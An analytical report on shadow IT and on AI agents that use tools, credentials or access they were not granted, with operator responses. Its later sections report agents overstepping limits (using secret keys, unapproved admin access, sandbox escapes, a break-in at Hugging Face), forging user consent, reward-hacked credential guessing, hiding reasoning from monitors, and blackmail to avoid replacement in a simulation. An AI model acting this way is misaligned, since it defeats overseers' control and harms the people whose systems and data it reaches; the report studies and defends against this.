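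One administrator did report that the store had replaced about half a dozen separate channels through which employees had been distributing apps they wrote themselves. The developers moved because the store brought them more users and feedback. Advice on substitution tends to focus on people who use unapproved tools and leave out developers like these. Beimborn and Palitza add that the hidden channels will survive if approval takes weeks or months.

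At the same company, the IT department learned that employees were sharing company documents through Dropbox. It supplied a direct substitute, an internal tool that had the same features but kept the files on the company's own servers. Again, there is no figure for how many people stopped using Dropbox.

IBM's app store, the largest in the paper, offered 400 outside apps and 100 internal ones, and had about 35,000 users by the end of 2011. Beimborn and Palitza also say a store could backfire, because easy installation might lead a company to buy more apps with less coordination.

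Low-code platforms let people build an application by arranging ready-made parts, with little or no programming. Klotz and colleagues list them among the technologies that make shadow IT easier, but an IT department can also offer one as a substitute. In their review, 14% of the studies mention IT departments that supply a platform for tools run by business units. The same platform can therefore be either shadow IT or an approved substitute, depending largely on who holds the account.

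Unlike ready-made substitutes, these platforms let employees build their own tools. Klotz and colleagues cite research by McGill suggesting that people perform better with applications they built themselves than with applications built by others. An employee who rebuilds a homemade tool on an approved platform can keep this benefit, which would be lost by switching to a standard product. The IT department then knows where the tool runs and can control its access to data, but it may not know what the tool calculates or whether the formula is right.

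### Comparing the official tool with private ones

If employees turn to unapproved tools because the official ones are poor, better official tools should bring them back. Researchers have paid little attention to this remedy. In the review by Klotz and colleagues, 41% of the studies name the shortcomings of official systems as a cause of shadow IT, but only 5% discuss fixing those shortcomings.

Haag and colleagues concluded that adapting and fine-tuning a mandatory system would probably not keep people from using others. In their laboratory experiment, participants who broke the rule and used another system thought the mandatory system was just as useful as participants who obeyed did.

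The finding is a good reason to distrust satisfaction surveys, because employees who use only the official system and those who work around it may say they find it equally useful.

The conclusion about improvements goes further than the evidence. The experiment compared people's opinions of a mandatory system, not a poor version of that system with a better one. Employees also choose a tool by comparing it with the alternatives. Suppose two colleagues both rate the official file-sharing system 5 out of 7. One uses it because he knows nothing better, while the other uses a private service she rates 7. Although they have the same opinion of the official system, improving it until she rated it 7 might well change what she does.

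In *The Influence of Private Alternatives on Employees' Acceptance of Organizational IS*, Ostermann, Holten and Franzmann (2020) surveyed 167 employees of various organizations about the systems they used to share documents and files, and asked separately how well the official and private systems performed. Employees who were not strongly attached to the official system were less satisfied with it when they knew a private one that performed well. Employees who were attached to it, mostly out of habit, did not show this pattern.

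Employees can therefore turn away from an official system that hasn't gotten any worse, just because they have found something better at home. As with other surveys, the causation could run the other way, since people annoyed with the official system may rate the alternative generously.

Ostermann and colleagues also found that employees who like to try new technology were more satisfied than others when the official system performed well. These employees are probably the most likely to open an unapproved account, so a good substitute has a chance of keeping them on approved tools. A mediocre one might satisfy only colleagues who would never have looked elsewhere.

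### The Pentagon's own chatbots

The US Department of Defense has gone from restricting public chatbots to supplying its own on a very large scale. On September 29, 2023, the Space Force, one of its branches, told members not to use government data with web-based generative AI. The tools were "not authorized" on government systems without specific approval, according to a Bloomberg story in Stars and Stripes (2023). The Space Force's technology chief cited concerns about cybersecurity and data handling, and promised new guidance within 30 days.

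The ban also covered Ask Sage, a platform that gives access to several companies' AI models and that its maker had designed as a secure alternative. At least 500 people in the Space Force had been using it. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, argued that the Air Force had already approved it, and said that some users in the Defense Department paid the $30 monthly fee themselves because the platform helped them write reports. Chaillan had an obvious interest in getting the ban lifted, but people rarely spend their own money on work software unless they need it.

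In 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT, a free chatbot for members of the Air Force and Space Force. Unapproved use continued in the Defense Department. In January 2025, employees used the Chinese company DeepSeek's new chatbot on their work computers for at least two days before the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks moved to block it. The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025) reports that officials were still working out how many employees had used it. This is weak evidence against the effectiveness of approved substitutes, because the users may have worked in parts of the department that NIPRGPT did not serve, or may only have been curious about a chatbot in the news.

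On December 9, 2025, the department opened a much larger substitute, GenAI.mil, for its roughly 3 million military and civilian staff, initially with a special version of Google's Gemini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in a message to the whole workforce, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The platform added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026.

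In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026), James Mazol, a senior research official, says about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, on what he called "homebrew" models. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a later and higher count.

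| Date | Number of people | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 80,000 | Staff using generative AI |
| August 31, 2026 | 1.7 million | Users of GenAI.mil |
| September 22, 2026 | About 500,000 | Users who seem to rely on it nearly every day |
| September 2026 | More than 2 million | Users in a single week |

The total of 1.7 million users that Mazol gave on September 22 was probably out of date, which would explain why it was lower than the number of people who used the platform in one week. The department had announced the same total three weeks earlier, when it added ChatGPT and Grok.

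Employees also build their own tools on the platform, as they would on a low-code platform, and approving the platform evidently does not determine who keeps track of those tools. By the spring of 2026, employees had created 100,000 agents to help with their jobs. In September, the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department was considering how to change its approach to integrating them.

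### What user numbers leave out

GenAI.mil is popular, but none of these figures measures unapproved use. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees use a public chatbot through private accounts. The company buys an approved chatbot, and 600 employees sign up, including all 300. Those 300 may have closed their private accounts, or they may use the approved chatbot for internal documents and the private one for everything else. The company's records show 600 users in either case, so they don't show whether unapproved use has fallen.

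The Pentagon's starting figure has a similar gap. Someone who drafted reports with ChatGPT on a private phone was unlikely to be counted among the 80,000. Some of the twentyfold growth since then may come from people who switched from unapproved tools, as the department would want, and some from people who had never used AI before. Only the first group's switch could reduce the security risk, because the second group had not been putting data into public chatbots.

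The department seems to have had trouble counting even the use of one chatbot on its own computers. In February 2025, Senator Budd's office (2025) published a letter asking how many employees had connected to Chinese servers through DeepSeek's app. To judge GenAI.mil as a substitute, the department would need such counts for all the main public chatbots in the months before and after December 2025. Network records could supply some of them. To cover private phones, the department would have to survey people anonymously and ask what information they had entered.

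In the Melbourne survey, which covered many employers, 70% of AI users used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. These shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both. For these people the employer's tool had not replaced the public ones, although some may have used public tools less than before, and their employers may have allowed both.

Comparing workplaces that provide a chatbot with workplaces that do not could wrongly make approved substitutes look useless or even harmful. Employers who buy AI tools probably have more employees who are keen on AI, and those employees are also more likely to try unapproved tools. Many employers hand out chatbot licences in batches, so they could avoid this problem by surveying employees with a licence and those still waiting for one, before and after each batch.

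### Why substitutes lose

*The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites earlier reporting that the launch of GenAI.mil was hasty and that some staff had not known about the platform. On the first day, a pop-up on people's computers read "I want YOU to use AI" and linked to a website. Employees who have never heard of an approved substitute, or who mistake the invitation for a scam, will keep using whatever they used before.

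Approved tools also tend to arrive late. In mid-June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived at the end of August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). By then the public had been using ChatGPT for almost four years.

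Some of this delay is unavoidable if an organization wants an approved tool. The military version keeps data inside its own environment, does not use them to train models, and lets employees enter sensitive but unclassified information, so someone has to check that its protections work. Meanwhile, the public versions keep improving, and the results of Ostermann and colleagues suggest that employees will notice. An organization can shorten the wait by giving new versions of familiar products a faster review than entirely new ones.

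Cost can weaken an approved substitute as well as delay it. An employer with hundreds of thousands of employees pays for every question they ask, so it has a reason to ration use or offer smaller models. Stanley worried that the Pentagon would not have enough computing capacity, and wanted models of the right size for each purpose. Smaller models are sensible for routine work, but an employee with a difficult task may find a better model on their own phone.

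Supervision is harder to fix because it is often why the company supplies a substitute. Beimborn and Palitza describe how mobile device management software gives the IT department extensive control over an employee's private phone. In some cases the company needs to be able to erase everything on a lost phone, including the owner's photographs. Keeping work apps in a separate area protects private data better, but the employee may then have to type a PIN every time they open one. Either way, employees give up some privacy or convenience in exchange for official permission, and a few will prefer not to register the phone.

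Employees may avoid a company chatbot if their employer can read the conversations. They may not want a manager to see that they asked how to write a simple formula, or that the chatbot wrote most of a report. Many people in the Melbourne survey had hidden their use of AI, and for someone who wants to do that, a private account is better than an approved one even if the two chatbots are identical. The employer could persuade some of these people to use the approved chatbot by telling them who can read their conversations and why, and by promising not to use the records to judge their performance.

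## Why AI agents reach for tools they were not given

Unlike a spreadsheet, an agent such as those that Pentagon employees built can start using other tools while it works, including ones nobody gave it. This is easy to confuse with shadow IT, in which an employee makes the choice, for example by installing an agent without approval. Here the agent itself chooses to use a tool, account or credential (a password or access key) outside its permissions, and the employee may not know. This can happen even when the IT department has approved the agent and its operator, the person or organization that deploys it, has set clear permissions.

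An employee's unapproved agent, such as a coding agent that a programmer installs on a work laptop, is ordinary shadow IT. Employees use these agents for much the same reasons as any other unapproved tool. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's count of developer environments in which 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments, and some of the connectors between agents and other software were missing from the central inventory.

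### Documented cases

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a report on the model's safety tests published on September 3, 2026, describes a simulation of how the model would behave as a coding agent for the company's own staff. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each redo it. Another AI model simulated the software tools' responses, and an automatic monitor rated the agents' conduct.

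In one task, a user asked the AI agent Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Nothing blocked the agent, but the user had not given it permission to use the service's secret access key. Astra found the key and used it to read Slack messages as the service. In another task, a user wanted fake accounts in a test workspace. Astra could not get access through the normal route, so it tried to create the accounts with administrative access that the user had not approved.

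The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The flags cover more than the use of unapproved tools, and include actions such as deleting data. Astra had fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials. In its short descriptions of the two examples, OpenAI does not say whether Astra told the user what it had done.

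Agents overreached much more often in tests that put an obstacle in their way. The table gives results for both models at their highest reasoning effort.

| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for another way after an access denial or similar warning | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get past a denial that told it not to attempt anything similar | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during an extremely hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |

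Much of the difference between 0.063% and 19% is probably because every run of the first test began with a refusal, while most coding tasks never involve one. The stakes in the first test were also mostly low, and OpenAI ran all three tests without the outside safeguards that might have stopped the agents.

Anthropic monitors how its models behave in internal use, including tests. According to its *System Card* (2026), in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions Claude Fable 5.1 got around a restriction to achieve some version of what the user wanted.

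In one case, a user told Fable 5.1 to post a code review. A second agent refused to post it without an order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent and gave it an order in the user's name, falsely adding that the user had written the review. An automatic check blocked the command.

In another case, an experiment needed computing power that another job was using, and deleting that job required the user's explicit approval. Fable 5.1 invented a quotation in which the user approved the deletion. The model had mentioned the deletion beforehand, but it apparently did not disclose that it had invented the quotation.

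When an outage interrupted the automatic permission check, a near-final version of the model wrote a script to get around future outages and saved it for reuse, much as an employee might build a homemade office tool.

Fable 5.1 was more open about what it did in an outside partner's test. In one of thousands of trials, it used a flaw in the test's sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, to read files outside. It altered nothing outside the evaluation and did not try to hide its actions. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same.

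Rates measured in tests need some caution because models often recognize that they are being tested. This might make a model behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks the situation isn't real. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the simulated coding runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Among tasks where neither model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. In November, cheema (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic had linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for the newer Mythos 5.2, but had said little about how it changed the model's behavior.

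### Causes that agents share with employees

The closest match between employees and AI agents is that both reach for other tools when the ones they were given don't fit the task. The laboratory staff who built a spreadsheet had expired reagents and no official system for tracking them. Astra had to add accounts through a route that refused it access. In the extreme case, the task is impossible with the permitted tools, and Anthropic has found that models then sometimes look for holes in their sandbox.

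An agent also needs much less effort than an employee to find its own solution. A team may need several days to build a tool, while an agent can try another account in seconds. Even an approval that takes only an hour is slow by comparison.

The lack of a quick way to ask explains some cases but not others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead (27%) although it had received only automated messages. An employee whose request sits unanswered in a queue may do much the same. Fable 5.1, however, had an official way to ask for permission and misused it, making up the user's words for a check meant to get the user's approval.

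Unclear rules matter too, and the evidence for this is better for agents than for employees. When the instructions for AISI's challenges did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. AISI could run nearly the same task hundreds of times and change the rule, which is not possible in an office. However, the runs took place in a simulation, Astra often suspected this, and AISI does not yet know how much the suspicion affected its choices.

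This fits OpenAI's own explanation of overreach in coding, which is that agents are too eager to finish and read instructions permissively, assuming they may do anything nobody has clearly forbidden. In the table of test results, both models respected a denial far more often when it told them not to try anything similar, which also fits this explanation. But the two tests differed in other ways, so the wording may not be the whole reason.

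Clear instructions can also be factually wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Employees are rarely misled like this about where they are working.

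OpenAI also tested a policy that told agents when to stop and get the user's approval, for instance before a purchase. In deliberately tricky office tasks, it lowered Sol's rate of harmful or unauthorized outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%. Most of Sol's improvement came from fewer unauthorized transactions, messages and data disclosures. Getting around restrictions was already rare in these tasks, at 0.4% for Sol and zero for Astra, so the results provide little evidence on whether such a policy keeps an agent away from unapproved tools.

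### How training can replace pressure to finish

An employee may feel pressure to finish a task because of a client, a bonus or a career. An agent can act as if it were under the same pressure without any of these motives, because of how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a simple program that checks only whether the task is complete.

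Suppose a model has to update a customer record behind a login page but has no password. In 90 of 100 attempts, it stops and reports the problem. In the other ten, it guesses a password, and four of the guesses succeed. A grader that checks only the record gives those four attempts 1 point each and the other 96 nothing, so guessing earns 0.4 points on average and honest reporting earns zero. Whether or not the model has any goal of its own, training on these scores makes guessing more common, which produces more successful guesses to reward in the next round.

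Anthropic found a very similar problem while training the model behind Fable 5.1. A small fraction of the tasks in a graphical interface began with a login screen but no suitable credentials, and some of the training rewarded attempts to get past the login. Anthropic then tested whether the habit had spread to tasks that had not shown this problem in training. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, tried to guess credentials in every run, and in about 20% of runs it also tried more serious ways of breaking out of the task's limits.

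An audit found that around half of these computer-use training environments rewarded such shortcuts or left them open. Anthropic temporarily removed those environments from future training. It missed the problem partly because it checked the environments with older models that were not capable enough to find some of the shortcuts.

The 100% rate does not prove that the faulty login tasks caused the guessing. All the other Claude models in the comparison guessed as well, so none could serve as a contrast. They may have learned to guess from similar tasks or from something else. To find out, Anthropic would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the faulty tasks and one without.

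Penalties can work in training even though an agent has nothing to lose. If the grader in the example also caught half of all guesses and deducted a point each time, guessing would earn −0.1 points on average, and training would favor reporting the problem. If it caught only a quarter, guessing would still earn 0.15 points. As with employees, a penalty does little if detection is unlikely. Unlike an employee, though, a model doesn't have to expect the penalty to be affected by it, because training changes the model either way.

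### Justifications and shame

Agents sometimes write things that resemble employees' excuses. Fable 5.1 worked around some safety checks that it seemed to regard as unfair, much as employees blame IT managers for unreasonable rules. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, in which case nobody would get hurt. That can be true in a test, but AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their limits.

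Nobody has shown that an agent feels discomfort about breaking a rule, so its excuse may just be a mistake about the facts or the rules. Its written reasoning may also not be the real cause of its action. It is therefore risky to apply findings about neutralization to agents. One such finding is that a good record helps people excuse a violation, but an agent may have no sense of having earned anything.

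An agent also has no job, bonus or reputation to lose. It may apologize after overstepping its permissions, but Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, argues that a model's apology is not evidence of anything. This is reasonable, because developers train models to respond politely to complaints, and a model could write the same apology whether or not it felt anything. Mythos 5.1's answers in Anthropic's interviews often included the caveat that it might describe its circumstances positively only because of its training. That caveat is no more reliable than the apology, but it is a good reason not to treat either as a sign of shame.

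### Many copies, great speed and full records

Every copy of a model has the same bad habits from the start, whereas an employee's bad habit spreads when colleagues imitate it. If an agent oversteps in 0.01% of completions, ten million completions will produce about 1,000 cases, and the same weakness may cause many of them.

The largest incident of this kind was in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype on hacking challenges, with their usual restrictions reduced. Agents escaped the test environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and accessed solutions to the test (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their task was to hack, so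 the incident does not show how often an office agent would do anything similar.

If 700 employees independently chose the same unapproved tool, their employer would have strong evidence that the official one was inadequate. The same choice by 700 copies of closely related models that can read each other's messages is much weaker evidence, because they may all be repeating one mistake.

Agents also act faster than people can review their work. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack, which is more than 100 an hour even if the agents spread them evenly over a full week. OpenAI has a monitoring system that flags misconduct by its internal coding agents within 30 minutes, according to AINews. That is much faster than an IT department that finds a spreadsheet after three years, but at the pace of the attack, agents could still take about 50 more actions in that time. A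 check that runs before each command avoids this delay, as in the case of Fable 5.1's false order.

Records of what agents do, however, can be far better than any for employees. An operator can store every command an agent runs, whereas an employee who uses a private phone leaves almost no trace at the company. After the July incident, two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI (METR, 2026). OpenAI also gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. People investigating unapproved chatbots at a bank could hardly get comparable records.

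Someone still has to search the records properly. Anthropic's first search for cases of unauthorized access covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it left out a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and the review found the same four incidents but no others as serious. OpenAI's records did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

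Records of an agent's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Reviewers can still see Astra's commands, but they may find it harder to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate violation.

A developer can also change an agent's habits more directly than an employer can change those of its staff. When denied access in a test that OpenAI had not used in training, Astra looked for a workaround less than a third as often as Sol did. But OpenAI changed many parts of the training between the two models, so the comparison does not show which change helped. Flags for credential searches increased, which suggests that one habit can get worse while most of the others improve.

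### What an agent's choice of tool reveals

An employee's unapproved tool often contains knowledge that the IT department lacks. The analyst who kept a delivery spreadsheet at the Australian transport utility, for example, knew what customers would ask and when, and a good replacement for the spreadsheet would have had to account for that.

An agent's choice of tool probably reveals less than an employee's. When Mythos 5.1 guessed a password, the guess showed that it lacked access, but not that the account was the right one for the job. Astra used a service's key because it was available and would open the messages. A person familiar with the team might have known that a colleague could supply the few messages needed, or that others in the channel would object to an agent reading them.

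An agent can learn a lot about its environment during a task, and it may notice faults that people have put up with for years. Fable 5.1 once rewrote a routine command to get past a malfunctioning security check that was blocking all its commands of that kind. Rewriting the command was a violation, but an employee blocked by the same fault would have had a legitimate complaint. In such cases, there is often more to learn from the obstacle than from the tool the agent used to get around it.

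An operator could test how much an agent's choice of tool reveals about what the organization should provide by giving the same task to different models, and to employees who know the work, with several suitable tools available. If they all preferred the same tool for reasons specific to the task, the agent's choice would deserve the same kind of attention as the analyst's spreadsheet. If the agent took whichever tool was easiest to reach, and switched when the operator rearranged them, its choice would be weak evidence of what the organization should provide.

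## How operators can respond to an agent's unapproved tool use

An operator who finds that an agent has used an unapproved tool can block the tool, approve it, ignore its use or supply a substitute. An IT department has much the same choices when it finds an unapproved tool in a business unit. Research on employees gives some idea of how each choice might turn out, but the differences between agents and employees probably make blocking more effective and ignoring more dangerous with agents.

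### Four responses

Banning employees from using a tool often fails because they can use it on a private phone. If an agent runs on the operator's computers, its traffic passes through connections that the operator controls, so a block can stop it completely. But an agent that cannot reach one website can try ten others within a minute, so a list of permitted destinations works better than a list of forbidden ones, which somebody has to extend after each incident.

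A block also leaves the task undone, and the employee who set it may look for a way around the block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Engineers at one customer, Gusto, were tired of the prompts and were moving towards bypassing the checks entirely. An employee can also give the work to an agent on a private laptop, and the evidence on bans applies to that case with little change.

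Ignoring an unapproved tool can be reasonable when it is as minor as the laboratory's list of expired reagents. With agents, small unapproved uses add up faster. If a company's agents complete 2,000 tasks a day and send a file to an outside service in one task out of 500, they send four files a day, or about 1,000 in a working year, without anyone having decided to send them. Employees also learn from colleagues that a rule can be ignored. An agent that starts each task afresh cannot learn this way, but one that reads scripts or notes from earlier runs might copy what it finds.

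Approving the tool is the fastest way to end the violation, and it makes sense if the tool is sound, but the operator may grant too much access. When someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full administrative control, and an automated check stopped it. An operator who approved that choice would have granted far more access than the task required. Approval should cover one tool and one kind of data, and it should expire.

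An approved substitute looks like the best response when the unapproved tool meets a real need. There is little evidence that substitutes draw employees away from unapproved tools, but two of the reasons they fail with employees hardly apply to agents. The operator can tell every agent about the substitute in its instructions, and an agent has no private account where it can keep using the old tool. An agent might still favor a public service that appears often in its training data. The operator can check this by counting calls to that service and to the substitute.

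### Whether an agent should stop at a limit

All four responses come after the fact. There is also a disagreement about what the agent should do when it first reaches a limit.

Microsoft favors having the agent stop. On September 14, 2026, it opened a six-week consultation on a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. According to Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, the draft would require a model to fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. Autonomous work would have an agreed stopping condition, and the model could not continue past it or restart without renewed authorization. The model also could not hide its actions from human auditors. Content from files, websites and other AI systems would have no authority by default, so a second agent's "go ahead" would not count as permission.

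The code covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not the other models it hosts, and Microsoft does not yet use it in training. A revised version is due towards the end of the year and will guide development from 2027. Until Microsoft trains a model on the code, we can't know how much it would change what a model does when it is denied access.

Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the broader argument in October that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker, even if it isn't malicious. Companies already limit powerful employees' privileges and log what they do. Nadella wants the controls on a model to sit outside it, and he wants an authorized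 person to always be able to stop it in the middle of a task.

In November he added that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail (Neely, 2026, *Treat your AI models as insider risk*). Existing insider-risk programs may need rewriting to cover agents. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out that US government programs date from a time when only people could be insiders.

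The best reason for an agent to stop at a limit is that it rarely knows why the limit exists. A file converter may be missing because nobody thought of it, or because the security team removed it after a leak. The agent sees the same error message in both cases. If it stops, the operator loses some time but knows what happened.

The opposing argument is that most stops concern harmless actions, and every stop delays work. An agent that pauses at 11 p.m. to ask about a routine command makes no progress overnight. Claude Code's auto mode addresses this problem by replacing most prompts with an automated check that blocks risky actions and allows the rest. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that adopted it, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Some of that difference may be because the most active programmers switched first.

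In practice, the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. The automated check sits outside the agent, as Nadella wants, and a blocked agent receives an instruction not to work around the block. But auto mode then lets the agent look for a safer way to finish without asking anyone, while a strict rule to stop and report would end the attempt there.

A sensible rule is that an agent can try another approach without asking if it needs no permissions beyond those it already has. If one installed program fails, trying another is ordinary problem-solving. But sending files to an unapproved service extends the agent's own permissions, so the agent should ask the operator first and wait for an answer.

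### What frequent prompts do to people

Having an agent wait for approval only helps if someone reads the request. In its original mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97%.

A careful reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do read some things, although they may have rejected many of those plans just because they wanted a different one. Almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

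The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

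The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own code. The decline over a session could also be partly due to which testers were left, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even so, real reviewers could do several times better than 13.6% and still miss most of the danger.

Anthropic's less flattering figures also deserve attention because it built the automated check and gains when its agents run longer. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, reviewers who performed like the testers would catch one or two of the dangerous actions, while the automated check would catch eight or nine and wrongly block about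 eight harmless ones. This comparison is rough because the rates come from different tests.

One of Nadella's principles is that no single model should check its own work. This is a reason not to rely on the automated check alone, because one Claude model judges the actions of another and the two may have similar blind spots. Anthropic reduces the risk by showing the check only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent's explanations cannot sway it. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

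An operator therefore has to treat human attention as scarce. A person who sees five requests a day, each with its reasons, may consider each one before answering, but probably won't at 200 a day.

### Approval after a violation

Suppose an agent sends files to an outside converter without approval, and the operator investigates and finds nothing wrong with the converter. The operator might approve it on the spot. The agents would then have the same tool as if one of them had asked first, but the approval could teach them that they don't need to ask.

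The difference matters most if records of the agent's work are used for training. Suppose an agent has no converter in 100 runs. In 80 it asks for one and stops, and in 20 it uploads the files without asking. After the operator approves the converter, the records show 20 finished tasks that used an approved tool and 80 unfinished tasks. A grader that checks only whether a task is finished would reward the uploads, just as it would reward guessing a password to finish a task. Asking would be rewarded if the grader instead considered what the agent was allowed to do at the time.

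Measuring the size of the effect would take an experiment. Many operators also rent a model from a developer, and their records may never be used to train it, so they should check whether they are. At Anthropic, for example, some accounts have opted in to having their data used for training and analysis.

Approving a violation after the fact can cause trouble even when no training is involved. When the automated check in Claude Code missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The user had approved something similar earlier, or had made a vague request such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check treated this as permission for more than it covered. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. An operator who writes "that's fine" after a violation leaves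 the same kind of ambiguous permission in the record.

Operators should judge an agent's unapproved tool use separately from the need behind it. One record covers what the agent did, which limit it crossed and what data it exposed. The act remains a violation even if the tool is later approved, and the operator should mark the run as a violation before anyone uses it for training or as an example for other agents. A second record describes the task the agent could not complete with its permitted tools, and the operator judges that need as if an employee had submitted it.

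This also prevents the opposite mistake, in which an operator annoyed by a violation refuses the tool as punishment. The next agent with the same task would then meet the same obstacle.

### A request route for agents

An operator who wants to reward agents for asking has to give them a way to ask. Auto mode provides part of this. When its check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a human, or ends the run if no human is available.

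But that route opens only after repeated failures, so an agent that gets a bad workaround past the check on its second attempt never reaches a person. The count of blocked actions also doesn't show what the agent was missing. A fuller route would let the agent describe what it needs before it tries anything.

To make a useful request, an agent should state the task, the step that failed and the permitted tools it has already tried. It should then name the tool or permission it wants, the data that would leave the organization, and how long the access should last. It should also explain what happens if the request is refused, because an employee may be happy to do the step by hand. Such a request fits in a few lines and resembles a plan more than a command. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands.

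Who should approve an agent's request depends on the risk involved. An automatic rule can approve a program that the IT department has already checked. The employee who set the task can give the agent access to a folder they control, but they usually cannot decide to send customer data to an outside company. A request to do that belongs with the security team or whoever is responsible for the data.

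The table shows how an invented company might divide 400 requests a week.

| Who answers | Example | Requests | Typical wait | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Install a program from the approved list | 340 | 5 seconds | None |
| Employee who set the task | Read a folder the employee controls | 45 | 10 minutes | 2.25 hours |
| Security team | Send files to an outside service | 15 | 4 hours | 5 hours |

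The people involved spend 7.25 hours a week on requests. Answering all 400 at three minutes each would take employees 20 hours, and they would probably stop reading the requests after the first few dozen. The division depends on a good approved list, because if the list is out of date, most of the 340 requests will go to people anyway.

While the agent waits for permission, it can work on parts of the task that do not need the missing tool. If there are none, it saves its progress and stops. It should not look for a similar tool. The agent has to treat silence as a refusal, and an automatic reply should state plainly that nobody has given permission yet, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes went ahead after automated messages alone.

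Approval should also never pass through the agent. Claude Fable 5.1 invented a user's consent when a check required it. The invention would have had no effect if users gave consent by changing a setting that the agent could read but not write.

One experiment suggests that an escalation channel can greatly change agents' behavior. *Adapting Insider Risk mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (Gomez, 2025) tested ten models in a simulated company where an agent could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Without countermeasures, the models resorted to blackmail in about 39% of runs on average. When they had an escalation channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to about 1%.

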